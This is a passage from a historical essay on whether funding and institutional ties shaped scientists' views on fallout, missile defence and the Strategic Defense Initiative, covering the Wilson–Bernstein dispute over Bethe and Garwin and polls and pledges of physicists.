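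Some of the published replies defend the linear no-threshold model itself. Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, in *Response to Calabrese and Selby "Mistakes discovered"*, answer that today's model rests mainly on studies of cancer in people, not on the genetics of 1956. They cite excess leukaemia and thyroid cancer after childhood doses below 10 rads. The International Commission on Radiological Protection adopted the linear assumption in the 1960s as a precaution and admitted that it might be wrong. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, also points to large groups of exposed people, including about 125,000 bomb survivors. These replies are persuasive about the present model, but they do not settle whether Dobzhansky and Demerec exaggerated, because a model can be correct even if some of its early supporters overstated their case. A dose of 10 rads is also about 100 times what Americans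 expected from 30 years of testing.

Others have defended the early experiments. Raman and Jha (2026), in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, examine work by Muller's student Ray-Chaudhuri that Muller cited repeatedly in his Nobel lecture. Ray-Chaudhuri had given fruit flies the same total dose at very different rates, some as low as 0.01 roentgen a minute, at which a dose of 400 roentgens takes about four weeks. The number of mutations depended on the total dose, not the rate.

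Calabrese complained of poor temperature control and a change in the fly strain partway through. Raman and Jha replied that Ray-Chaudhuri described the limitations himself and repeated the experiment eight times with consistent results. Still, 400 roentgens is thousands of times the dose from fallout. The experiment was good evidence that slow exposure did not protect flies from large doses, but it couldn't show what a tenth of a roentgen would do.

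Many of the people in these arguments have possible interests in them. The Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have paid for some of Calabrese's research on dose and response. Raman, who heatedly defends Ray-Chaudhuri, worked in the department that Ray-Chaudhuri built. One of Little's co-authors works for a research institute of the Japanese electricity industry, which would presumably benefit from a threshold, yet he signed a defence of the linear model. *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, Beyea's reply to Calabrese, makes the more useful point that scientists can disagree because they start from different default hypotheses. When data are sparse, a geneticist who assumes proportional harm and a physician who assumes a threshold may both reasonably keep their views.

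### The British atomic scientists

The Atomic Scientists' Association, Britain's main organisation of nuclear scientists, included government employees as well as academics. Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*, describes the association as ambivalent towards the state. He attributes this largely to its members' backgrounds in government service and to its self-imposed principle of "objectivity" in political matters.

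Despite its members' government ties, the association published a statement on the hazards of strontium from hydrogen bomb tests in April 1957, a few weeks before Lewis's paper appeared. The ties may still have influenced what it said, since an organisation that wanted to seem objective could publish an estimate of the danger more easily than ask the government to stop testing. Such an influence would be closer to self-censorship about policy than to a change in risk judgment.

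The British case is only a partial test of Kopp's explanation. Britain was testing its own hydrogen bomb that spring, so its government had the same kind of stake as the AEC. Scientists in a country with good geneticists and no weapons programme would be a more informative comparison.

### What affiliation explains

Working for the AEC was a good predictor of what a scientist said in public about whether the tests were acceptable. It probably predicted his beliefs about small doses less well, after accounting for whether he was a geneticist or a physician. Research money alone predicted little, at least among the geneticists whose cases historians have described. Access to secret information also explains little of the split, because both sides had access to the main biological evidence and Knapp's access to secret information made him more alarmed.

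The effect of politics is harder to separate from that of employment. A scientist who thought the bomb kept the peace had reason both to join the AEC and to accept the risks of testing, so he might have held the same views if he had stayed at a university. Beadle thought that people on both sides tended to fit the biology to their opinions about war, and the records of Teller and Pauling partly support this.

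A historian could improve on a table of ten famous names by taking every scientific witness from the congressional hearings of 1957 and 1959 and recording each one's field, employer, grants, consulting and clearance. Coders who did not know the witness's name or employer could then read the testimony and record separately whether he expected a threshold, how many people he thought the tests would harm, and whether he considered that number acceptable. Libby and Lewis, for example, might agree on one of these questions and disagree on another.

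The most informative comparisons would be within a field, such as between geneticists at Oak Ridge and geneticists at universities. If the AEC's geneticists gave lower risk estimates than their university colleagues, discipline could not explain the difference. If they gave the same estimates but more often called the risk acceptable, their employer or their politics would seem to have influenced their policy judgments more than their scientific estimates.

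The results would still need careful interpretation. The committee chose its witnesses, and Jolly's finding suggests that many physicians stayed out of the public argument because they disapproved of it. Few geneticists worked in AEC laboratories, so a large difference in that group could be due to chance. Testimony also records only what scientists were willing to say to Congress. Comparing it with their letters, as Seltzer did for Dobzhansky and Demerec, would help show whether they censored themselves. Letters from before and after a scientist joined the AEC could also show whether the scientist already held the same views or changed them after joining.

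## Paid consultants in the missile defence debate

Historians can sort the scientists in the fallout dispute by employer, because everyone knew who the employers were. Paid consulting is harder to trace, since a professor could advise a missile company for years without his readers knowing. Such consulting has become the main issue in a dispute among historians about the missile defence debate, the next major public argument over nuclear weapons.

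An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is a rocket built to destroy an incoming warhead. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the Army and the Air Force signed the first contracts for feasibility studies in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The first design was Nike-Zeus. In 1963 the Army proposed its successor, Nike-X, a massive system meant to protect cities from a Soviet attack. Neither system went into service.

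In 1967 President Johnson's administration announced a smaller system, Sentinel, which would cost about $5 billion and protect cities from the few missiles China might soon have. Supporters called this a "thin" defence. After Sentinel alarmed the public, President Nixon redirected the programme in 1969 to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack and renamed it Safeguard.

### Why physicists opposed it

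The main technical objection concerned decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, and the two can look the same on radar. If an attacker launches 20 missiles, each releasing one warhead and nine balloons, the defenders face 200 objects. With 100 interceptors that all work perfectly, they can hit only half of the objects, so on average ten warheads get through. They could buy another 100 interceptors, but the attacker could respond with more balloons, which cost far less.

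Air slows a balloon more than a warhead, so defenders can tell them apart by waiting until both fall into the atmosphere. Defenders then have only seconds to act, so they need fast interceptors close to whatever they protect. The Army had designed the Sprint interceptor to do this for Nike-X, and then included it in Sentinel. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account of the campaign against the system, quotes a letter to Bethe from an opponent named Mack, who had learned that the proposed Seattle base was five miles from the city centre. He feared that Sprints near cities would make the thin defence look like "a destabilizing 'thick' defense".

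Mack used "destabilizing" to mean that the system would make nuclear war more likely. In the theory of strategic stability, neither side will strike first if both know that the other could still retaliate. Defending cities weakens this assurance, because the defended side might hope to survive retaliation. The Soviet Union could respond by building more missiles, and the United States had already aimed more of its own at Moscow because of the defences there. Defending missile silos, however, protects the ability to retaliate. A physicist could therefore use the theory to oppose Sentinel and still favour research on defending silos.

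Many government advisers had privately opposed the earlier systems. Primack and von Hippel, both physicists, complained that officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about how well Sentinel and Safeguard would work. In a letter to Physics Today (1968), one writer said that scientists had a duty to protect the public from "scientific hoaxes", and gave the ABM as the example. The writer had heard that the president's science advisers had recommended against it.

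### Bethe, Garwin and *Scientific American*

In March 1968, Bethe and Richard Garwin published an unclassified analysis of missile defence in *Scientific American*. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had turned Teller and Ulam's idea into a design for the first hydrogen device in 1951. Both men had sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The Federation of American Scientists summarised their argument in its newsletter that April, writing that China could nullify the $5 billion Sentinel system by combining missile tactics with cheap devices for getting past the defence. It also reported that the Pentagon was discussing improvements to Sentinel's interceptors and radar, apparently in partial response to the article.

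Bethe and Garwin's point about decoys has held up well. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a critique of the Trump administration's missile defence plan, puts American spending on such defences at more than $500 billion over about seven decades. Nobody has shown that any of these defences could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Whatever they earned from contractors did not lead Bethe and Garwin to oversell missile defence to the magazine's readers.

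Garwin continued to dissent in public, opposing Safeguard in 1969 and also a government-backed supersonic airliner. Von Hippel writes in *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that Nixon disbanded the science advisory committee in 1973 "probably in significant part" because Garwin had gone public on these two issues. If so, his dissent may have led his colleagues on the committee to lose their access to the White House.

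A security clearance could make criticism of weapons programmes more effective. Later critics valued Garwin's access to secrets. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a collaborator recalls that having Garwin as a co-author "inoculated us" against the reply that outsiders' calculations were irrelevant because outsiders had not seen the classified data.

Bethe and Garwin became models of the scientist who serves the government without belonging to it. Garwin and von Hippel, in *In Memoriam*, praised Bethe as an exemplary "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, described him as a man who had designed nuclear bombs and later warned presidents and the public about them. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025) wrote about Garwin in *Physics Today* after he died that year. The same few people wrote much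 of this praise about one another. It may still be accurate, but historians have reason to check it against private papers.

### Wilson's argument

In *Strange Stability* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, the historian who traced nonlinear optics to defence consultants, argues that the scientists who created the field of arms control were much less independent than they seemed. They advised the government and warned the public while representing weapons laboratories and contractors. Two of the book's chapters are titled "Concealing Conflicts" and "Performing Opposition".

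He also disputes the usual history of strategic stability. As he told the Harvard Gazette, American strategists were already talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before anyone had a theory of stability, so the theory cannot have produced the policy. Strategists later applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify what they wanted for other reasons. He says they always wanted more research and development to make better weapons.

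The alternative was disarmament, and the arms controllers argued hard against it. They said nobody could verify it. They also said it would be unstable, because nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb and the first country to rearm would have a large advantage. Wilson rightly points out that this argument suited the research organisations they represented, but that does not make it wrong. A critic of disarmament with no contracts would have faced the same problem of verification.

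Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, a reader's account of Wilson's book that applies it to AI policy, reports that Wilson calls this position the "doctrine of development without deployment". An adviser who held it could oppose putting a weapon into service while supporting, and perhaps working on, the research behind it. Matias also retells Wilson's account of the 1968 article, in which Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft supporting the ABM system and the editors of *Scientific American*, through "assertive hand-holding", got them to argue against the system instead. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

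If that account is right, a magazine influenced what Bethe and Garwin said in public more than any patron did, and the article is poor evidence of what either man thought in private.

Wilson made the case against the two men separately in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, dated 5 January 2026 on Harvard University's *Benjamin Wilson* page. According to the *Bulletin*'s summary, reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026), the two became public "opponents" of the Pentagon's systems but "kept doing private work on behalf of the administration's policy".

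The article relies on about ten archival documents, six of them from Bethe's papers. They include:

- a 1960 memorandum by the president's science advisers about Nike-Zeus, and a letter from Bethe about it;
- an 18-page report on missile defence from October 1965 by the advisers' Strategic Military Panel;
- a letter from Garwin to every US senator in July 1969.

For the book, Wilson also used material in Bethe's papers about the writing of the 1968 article.

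Readers of the book have drawn different conclusions about the advisers' motives. Publishers Weekly's page on *Strange Stability* says they had a "financial incentive" to escalate the arms race. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in an endorsement on Allstora's page for *Strange Stability* (2025), calls the book a tale of "collaboration and self-deception", which is closer to motivated reasoning than to greed. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that these scientists served forces they claimed to oppose "sometimes without realizing they were doing it". Matias cites a review for the U.S. Naval Institute in which Commander Michael Axel gives another reason for the scientists' influence, one that would hold even if nobody had paid them. He argues that countries hardly ever use nuclear weapons, so officials have little experience to go on and feel they must rely on experts' forecasts.

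### Bernstein's challenge

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published several objections to Wilson's article. Its *Hans Bethe* page lists replies by von Hippel, the analyst Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein. In late August 2026, the page listed no answer from Wilson.

Bernstein (2026), who wrote the study of the hydrogen bomb decision with Galison, published his reply, *Responsibility in scholarship*, on 3 April. He wrote that the article was closer to "a litigator's brief" than to a fair-minded study. He referred to the article "as originally published on Jan. 5", which suggests that the *Bulletin* later changed it, but he didn't say how.

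Several of Bernstein's objections concern how Wilson read particular documents. In 1960 the science advisers wrote that "there may be valid arguments" about Nike-Zeus, and Wilson reported that they said there were valid arguments. Bernstein is right that this removes a qualification, and the advisers may have chosen "may" deliberately.

Bernstein also questions Wilson's claim that Bethe recommended $335 million for the ABM that year. After comparing Bethe's letter with the memorandum it discusses, he finds the recommendation ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. The difference matters for Bethe's reputation but perhaps less for Wilson's thesis, because the cut is less than a fifth of Wilson's figure. If the programme was anywhere near $335 million, Bethe would still have been supporting a large research budget.

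The 1965 report raises a bigger problem. Bernstein accepts that Wilson quoted it accurately, but says Wilson left out a warning near the beginning that deploying a missile defence might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". The panel's support for more design work and research might also have been a compromise among its 11 members, some of whom may have wanted to give the ABM's supporters a little to avoid giving them the rest. Wilson didn't investigate this possibility in the article.

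The article should have included that warning, because without it the panel looks friendlier to missile defence than it was. The warning weakens Wilson's portrait of the advisers as servants of the ABM programme, but it supports his more general claim about their doctrine, since advising continued research while doubting the wisdom of deployment is what he means by development without deployment. If the report was a compromise, however, it can't show what Bethe or Garwin wanted.

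Bernstein disputes how firmly the two men opposed missile defence, even in public. *Scientific American* claimed that their article would "nullify the effectiveness" of Sentinel and every other system yet proposed, but they wrote only of reducing the effectiveness of an elaborate system. In a 1980 book on Bethe, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who is not related to the historian, read the article as allowing that a defence might work for a single point such as a missile site. If that reading is right, they did not contradict themselves by privately supporting work on a limited defence. But the Federation of American Scientists, like the magazine, thought they had shown how to nullify the system, so even sympathetic readers could miss the qualification.

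Garwin's 1969 letter to senators is Barton Bernstein's best evidence against the charge of concealment. In the third paragraph, Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard". He then argued against the system on grounds of cost, effectiveness and need, and called on other scientists and engineers to speak out. Wilson used only a small part of the letter. Garwin would hardly have told the whole Senate about his defence work if he had been trying to hide it. In the passages Bernstein quotes, however, Garwin does not disclose who had paid for the work.

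Garwin also told the senators that he might support "a reorientation" of the programme to protect many targets of low value. Bernstein thinks he said so reluctantly. A reader who agrees with Wilson would notice that Garwin, even while strongly attacking Safeguard, did not rule out a different missile defence.

Bernstein also objects to Wilson's account of motive. Wilson admits that it is hard to say why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, then says they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein sees no evidence that they did. He also questions the article's "military-industrial complex" framework, mainly because Wilson assumes, without showing how, that Bethe's financial ties to contractors shaped his views. Bernstein argues that an honest analyst could have changed his mind several times about a complicated weapon. He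 and Galison found many such changes in the hydrogen bomb debate, and money explained few of them.

He asks why Wilson did not interview Garwin, who was available until at least mid-2024, or use the magazine's editorial files. He also asks about Garwin's papers in Philadelphia, most of which were open by late 2024, although that was late for a book published in November 2025. He points out that Wilson's 2014 dissertation and his 2015 article with Kaiser treated the two physicists differently. Scholars can change their minds when they find new documents, but Wilson's readers would benefit from knowing which documents changed his.

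Other historians can't easily settle these questions, because the government has closed Bethe's papers for national security reasons. Bernstein has asked Wilson and the *Bulletin* to post copies of the documents online.

### Were they paid?

Bernstein accepts that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors and disputes only their effect. But he asks for firm evidence that Garwin consulted for any outside contractor after about 1952, when Garwin joined IBM, and strongly suspects there is none.

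Garwin's own recollections suggest otherwise. In a 1986 interview with the historian Finn Aaserud, published by the American Institute of Physics, he said that he had advised two companies, Avco and General Dynamics, on how ballistic missiles re-enter the atmosphere (Aaserud 1986, *Richard Garwin*). He gave no dates, but General Dynamics acquired its missile business, Convair, in 1953 and 1954, and Avco set up its re-entry research laboratory in 1955, so he probably did at least some of this work after 1952. It could still have ended long before 1968.

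He also told Aaserud that on joining IBM he had offered to hand over his consulting fees and travel payments to the company, to avoid a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Only in about the previous ten years had he begun to keep some of the money from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, and he did that work during his own holidays. If he remembered correctly, the contractors' payments did not enrich him, and "financial incentive" is a poor description of his position in 1968. But consulting also gave him interesting problems and access to officials, which he could have wanted to keep.

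A contractor's money could have encouraged either side of the debate, depending on what the company built. Companies that built missiles and their re-entry vehicles could profit if the Pentagon worried about Soviet defences and paid for better ways of getting through them. A consultant to such a company would have learned a lot about decoys and had some reason to believe they worked. A consultant to a company that built interceptors would have had the opposite interest. A historian who records only that a critic took "defence money" would miss this difference.

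### Did the money change what they thought?

To show that payment changed Bethe's or Garwin's views, a historian would need to know what each man thought about missile defence before his contracts began. Those of Wilson's documents that Bernstein discusses start in 1960 and show support for continued research in both 1960 and 1965. That consistency fits either a man whose clients had influenced him early or one who had always believed in research and whom companies hired for his knowledge.

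Critics without such ties provide a rough comparison. The physicist Ralph Lapp had long been a nuclear specialist for the Defense Department, but gave up all his government connections. He was "thus free to speak out", Time wrote in its report of his speech attacking the decision to deploy a thin defence. He called the decision a political move to deprive the Republicans of an issue, and warned that the system could harm the people it was supposed to protect. Lapp was blunter about the politics than Bethe and Garwin, which may suggest that insiders kept such views to themselves. But all three agreed that the country should not deploy Sentinel, so contractors' money can't explain why physicists opposed it.

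### Did it limit the alternatives they considered?

Wilson's strongest claim is that ties to contractors narrowed the range of policies advisers were willing to recommend. Panels did advise against deployment, support research and treat disarmament as unrealistic. The 1972 treaty that ended the argument followed the same pattern. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two ABM sites each but allowed them to go on developing land-based interceptors, and both continued to improve their offensive missiles.

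It is less certain that payment caused this narrow range of advice. Lapp had no government projects, yet he also favoured an option short of disarmament, which was for the United States to rely on its existing deterrent against China. Even Pauling, who had no known tie to the AEC, said in 1958 that the great stockpiles would prevent war. Selection could also have narrowed the advice, because officials were unlikely to appoint someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons to a panel on improving them. And an adviser who thought disarmament desirable but hopeless might have kept quiet about it to win the smaller argument over Sentinel.

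Historians could distinguish between these explanations by comparing more people. They might start with the scientists Anne Cahn studied in 1971 in her research on the missile defence debate, and record which were paid by contractors, which had only a security clearance and which had neither. They could then compare what each group recommended on deployment, research and disarmament. If Wilson is right, scientists with contracts should have been no keener than the others to deploy Sentinel, but noticeably keener to fund research on its successor.

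## Polls of physicists and collective refusals of military money

Bethe, Garwin and their fellow advisers were a few dozen eminent people. Most American physicists never advised the Pentagon, and surveys, protests and petitions are the main record of their opinions.

A research centre at Berkeley ran the largest survey in 1969, questioning just over 60,000 full-time professors across all subjects, including 1,707 physicists. The political scientist Everett Ladd and the sociologist Seymour Lipset analysed the answers in *Science* in 1972. *Harwell's industrial-contract research thrives* (1972), a set of news items in *Physics Today*, reported their findings.

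### Physicists' politics in 1969

Physicists were the most liberal of the natural scientists. Sixty-seven per cent wanted the United States to leave Vietnam at once or reduce its involvement, more than in any other natural science, and only 31 per cent approved of classified weapons research on campus. These results count against the idea that military money made scientists reluctant to criticise the government, which should have made physicists among the most cautious professors on campus.

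The most successful physicists were even more critical. Ladd and Lipset defined "achievers" as those who taught at elite universities and had published at least ten works in two years. Among these physicists, 81 per cent opposed the government's Vietnam policy and only 20 per cent approved of classified weapons research on campus. They were older than their colleagues, so youth cannot explain their views. Across all disciplines, professors who had recently been paid consultants to a federal agency were somewhat more liberal than the rank and file.

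These results rule out a simple theory in which more military money means less criticism. They don't show that the money had no effect, because Ladd and Lipset compared whole fields, not physicists with different patrons. Their consultants could have worked for any agency, and agencies probably preferred eminent people, who were more liberal anyway. The survey also left out the weapons laboratories. If physicists comfortable with weapons had gone to work there, those left in the universities would have been more critical than the profession as a whole. And a physicist could want the United States to leave Vietnam without thinking nuclear weapons were especially dangerous.

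Ladd and Lipset thought physicists were liberal partly because they had little contact with business. Only 2 per cent of physicists had received money from private industry in the previous year, compared with 10 per cent of chemists. This explanation depends on patrons influencing opinion, but it leaves out physicists' largest patrons. When *Physics Today* asked whether funding cuts might change physicists' politics, Lipset said that scientists' general attitudes "would not really change over money". He did not explain why business contacts would affect their politics when government money did not.

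### March 1969 and the protests against JASON

On 4 March 1969 professors and students at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss its military uses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which later campaigned against missile defence, grew out of the protests. The protesters also helped persuade MIT to give up its Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Draper. In Bridger's view, the Manhattan Project generation had mostly worried about their own part in weapons work, while the protesters of the late 1960s attacked universities and professional societies. Charles Schwartz, once an adoring student of Weisskopf, led radical protests inside the American Physical Society.

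Because MIT relied heavily on the Pentagon, the protest there is further evidence that dependence did not prevent dissent on campus. But a physics professor could ask MIT to give up a weapons laboratory without risking his own salary, unlike the engineers who worked there. Students and professors at Princeton also argued about military ties, although the university did little weapons research.

Other protesters targeted individual physicists. JASON was a group of about 35 scientists, nearly all of them physicists, who met in the summer to work on secret problems for the Pentagon. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) describes two of its Vietnam studies. In 1966 its members reported that bombing had killed a great many people but had done little to stop supplies moving down the Ho Chi Minh trail. They proposed an electronic barrier instead, in which sensors would detect movement,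 computers in Thailand would locate it, and aircraft would bomb the spot. In another study, Freeman Dyson and three colleagues advised against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

Outsiders learned about JASON only in 1971, from the leaked Pentagon Papers. The following June, demonstrators in Paris questioned Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate who had helped write the bombing study, and kept him from finishing a series of physics lectures. In July, others stopped Sidney Drell from lecturing in Rome. When he refused to denounce JASON at a summer school in Corsica, the school closed a week early. Physics Today reported that pickets stood outside Columbia's physics building every Wednesday from March, and that in August demonstrators kept a 24-hour vigil outside the home of JASON member Henry Foley. Science for the People's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* reprints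 a leaflet that listed the members by name and accused them of taking part in a "war of genocide".

Several people on such lists opposed the war. Marvin Goldberger, who chaired JASON's steering committee until 1966, called American involvement "completely immoral". The members said in their defense that their advice had helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Their critics, some of whom had investigated American bombing for an unofficial war crimes tribunal, replied that the Pentagon had drawn the physicists into approving weapons that killed civilians.

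Both sides had a point. JASON's members told their patron that its bombing was failing, which paid advisers afraid of losing their contracts might not have done, but the alternative they proposed was a more precise way of bombing. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, worked on the barrier because he hoped it would help end the war. When military leaders used it to prolong the war, he resigned quietly and did not join the public protests. Newspaper readers would not have known that he opposed the war, although a poll would have counted him as an opponent.

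### The Mansfield Amendment, and which came first

The Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon research to relate to specific military functions, became law in late 1969. A year later Congress weakened it to require only that the Secretary of Defense consider a project potentially relevant to a military function. *Science Board and OSTP want to dump academic pork barrel*, a 1985 Physics Today article, attributed the end of federal money for university research equipment to the amendment and campus opposition to the Vietnam War.

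The protest at MIT and the survey of professors both came before the job market collapsed in 1971, and the protest came about eight months before the amendment. These dates do not fit very well with the idea that physicists turned against the military once it stopped paying them. But one nuclear physicist surveyed by the American Physical Society in 1981 dated the decline in support for science to about 1967, so growth in that support may have stopped before most of the protests began.

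The causation may also have run the other way. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over academic research, and campus protest strengthened his argument. Nixon got rid of his science advisers after some of them opposed him in public. The war probably contributed to both the dissent and the cuts, since it angered professors and competed with research for federal money. Because these events all happened within about four years, nobody can isolate the effect of the cuts.

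The 1980s are a better test, because military funding was growing. By 1986 the Pentagon controlled 73 per cent of federal spending on research and development, according to Robert Park of the American Physical Society. Physicists organised their largest refusal of military money in those years, so they evidently did not need a funding cut to start criticising the military.

### The pledge against Star Wars

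On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It had a planned budget of $26 billion over five years for lasers, particle beams and other defences.

In 1985 SDI officials began recruiting university researchers. Their chief scientist for academic research, James Ionson, suggested that professors' participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous. His suggestion angered people who might otherwise have ignored the programme. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, MIT's president, Paul Gray, accused the officials of trying to use universities as political instruments.

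At Cornell, the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund and the postdoctoral researcher David Wright began circulating a pledge among the faculty that June. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois. The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued that Congress would see any application for the money as a scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers came with it. A signer could therefore object to lending the program credibility as well as to the weapons themselves.

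The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported in October that it had reached more than 40 campuses. A majority of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, as had a third of Harvard's physicists. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They claimed majorities in 59 physics departments and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986), 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20.

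The twelve physicists who protested against the hydrogen bomb in 1950 were mostly established professors. A graduate student and a postdoctoral researcher started the 1985 campaign, and its signers included 2,800 graduate students, who had no permanent jobs.

By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed the petition, but it had made less progress among engineers. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated, according to Physics Today, that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts. He expected most of those who took part to come from microwave and device physics and from particle-beam physics, the fields with the most to gain.

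Ionson dismissed the pledge, saying that most signers worked in subjects "not germane" to SDI. If he was right, many of them had refused money that nobody was going to offer them. A cosmologist who lived on NSF grants, for example, gave up very little by signing. SDI's university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. It could have lost any 2,700 of them and still spent its budget, though perhaps on weaker research.

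But signing carried some risk. Physicists at Princeton were signing too, and Elliott Lieb, a professor of physics and mathematics there, told a reporter that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. His colleague Peter Meyers, an assistant professor, said in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) that the military was "where the money is these days". In July 1985 Donald Hicks, soon to become the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate committee that he did not want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. A physicist with an unrelated Navy grant therefore had reason to hesitate before signing a public list.

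Not everyone who stayed off the list supported SDI. Jack Ruina of MIT was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but objected to pressure on colleagues who wanted the money (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). Arno Penzias of Bell Laboratories refused to sign the Union of Concerned Scientists' separate statement against SDI because he had not studied the research. Robert Wilson, a Bell colleague who shared his Nobel Prize, signed it.

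Scientists in government and industrial laboratories protested without promising to refuse money. In a 1986 letter to Congress, they wrote that Reagan's goal was not feasible in the foreseeable future and asked for a smaller, exploratory programme. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explained that laboratory staff had little control over who paid for their work, so taking the pledge might amount to promising to resign. Their employment seems to have affected what these dissenters were willing to do more than what they believed.

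A historian could learn more from the 20 Illinois physicists who had not signed by September than from the national total. If most of them held Pentagon contracts and most of the 53 signers did not, that would suggest that funding affected who signed. The historian would still need letters or interviews to find out whether the contracts had changed the nonsigners' opinions or only kept them quiet.

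### What the polls found

A petition reaches people through friends and colleagues, who may also pressure them to sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid Hart Research Associates to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. It published the results in March 1986.

| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
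| Deploy the system? | 62% | 23% |
| Test it? | 49% | 43% |
| Do basic laboratory research on it? | 21% | 77% |

With a sample of 549, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. The gap on testing could therefore be due to chance, but the other three gaps are much too large for that. The sponsor had an obvious interest in the result, and the wording of the questions could have favored its side. Still, it published the answer on basic research, which was awkward for a campaign to refuse research money.

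More of these physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, and 47 per cent approved of Reagan's overall performance. They objected to SDI for specific reasons rather than out of hostility to weapons in general. Two-thirds thought it unlikely to protect the whole population, and 83 per cent expected the Soviet Union to find effective countermeasures. In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in November 1985, by contrast, 58 per cent of the public thought a Star Wars system could work.

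The physicists in the sample supported research but opposed deployment, the position that Benjamin Wilson connected with Bethe and Garwin's ties to contractors. Few of those polled can have been consultants to missile companies, so an adviser could easily have held this position without a contract. However, physicists in general have an interest in research budgets, and Hart's question was about "basic" research, which was easy for them to support.

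Two polls of the National Academy of Sciences show how much polling method matters. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members living in the United States. He told them in his first sentence that he thought SDI was "doomed to failure" and that he would use the results to lobby Congress. Of the 530 members who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. Those 461 were only 31 per cent of the members he asked, and supporters had little reason to reply.

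Later that year three Cornell physicists raised $8,000 for a social science institute at their university to run a more careful poll of Academy members in the physical sciences, mathematics and engineering. The institute sent up to three mailings, then telephoned people who had not replied, and got answers from 74 per cent. Of these, 78 per cent thought the chances of building, within 25 years, an effective defence that could survive attack were poor or extremely poor. Even if everyone who did not answer had been an optimist, the pessimists would have made up about 58 per cent of the whole group. Physics Today adds that 59 members refused to take part. Those who disliked the questionnaire were evenly divided over whether it was biased for or against SDI.

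Frederick Seitz, who had discussed the hydrogen bomb on the radio with Bethe in 1950, now led a pro-SDI group of about 90 scientists, around half of them physicists. He objected that most of the critics in the Academy had never worked on the programme and so did not understand it. Hart's interviewers had found more opposition among physicists who said they knew most about SDI, but these physicists were rating their own knowledge. None of the polls separated people who had seen the secret research from those who had not. The pollsters also questioned each person only once, so the results can't show whether anyone changed their view after taking or losing a military contract.

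### The 1987 study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society was better placed to answer Seitz, because it had arranged for a group of scientists to see secret information. The society's Council had authorised the group's study in November 1983, and the Pentagon encouraged it. Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's head of research, hoped that an independent report would help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims". The White House science adviser offered to look for federal money, but the society instead took $200,000 each from two private foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, and paid the rest itself.

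The group's members had close ties to the military in other ways. Its chairmen were Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, and Nicolaas Bloembergen, whose defence consulting on lasers in the 1960s had helped to start nonlinear optics. Five of the 15 members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or the US Military Academy. If such ties controlled technical judgment, this group should have produced a favourable report.

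In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues concluded that every candidate directed-energy weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Chemical lasers, the most developed type, had reached a little over 200 kilowatts and would need at least 20 megawatts. Another type produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules and would need 100 megajoules, a 10,000-fold increase. Scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before they could make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work.

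The group said there was not enough information to tell whether beam weapons were possible, which was more cautious than the petitioners' claims. Jay Orear of Cornell had asked the Council to warn the public, without waiting for the study, that a perfect shield was a "scientific hoax." The Council sent his proposal to a committee. When the report came out in April 1987, the society urged the government not to commit early to deployment.

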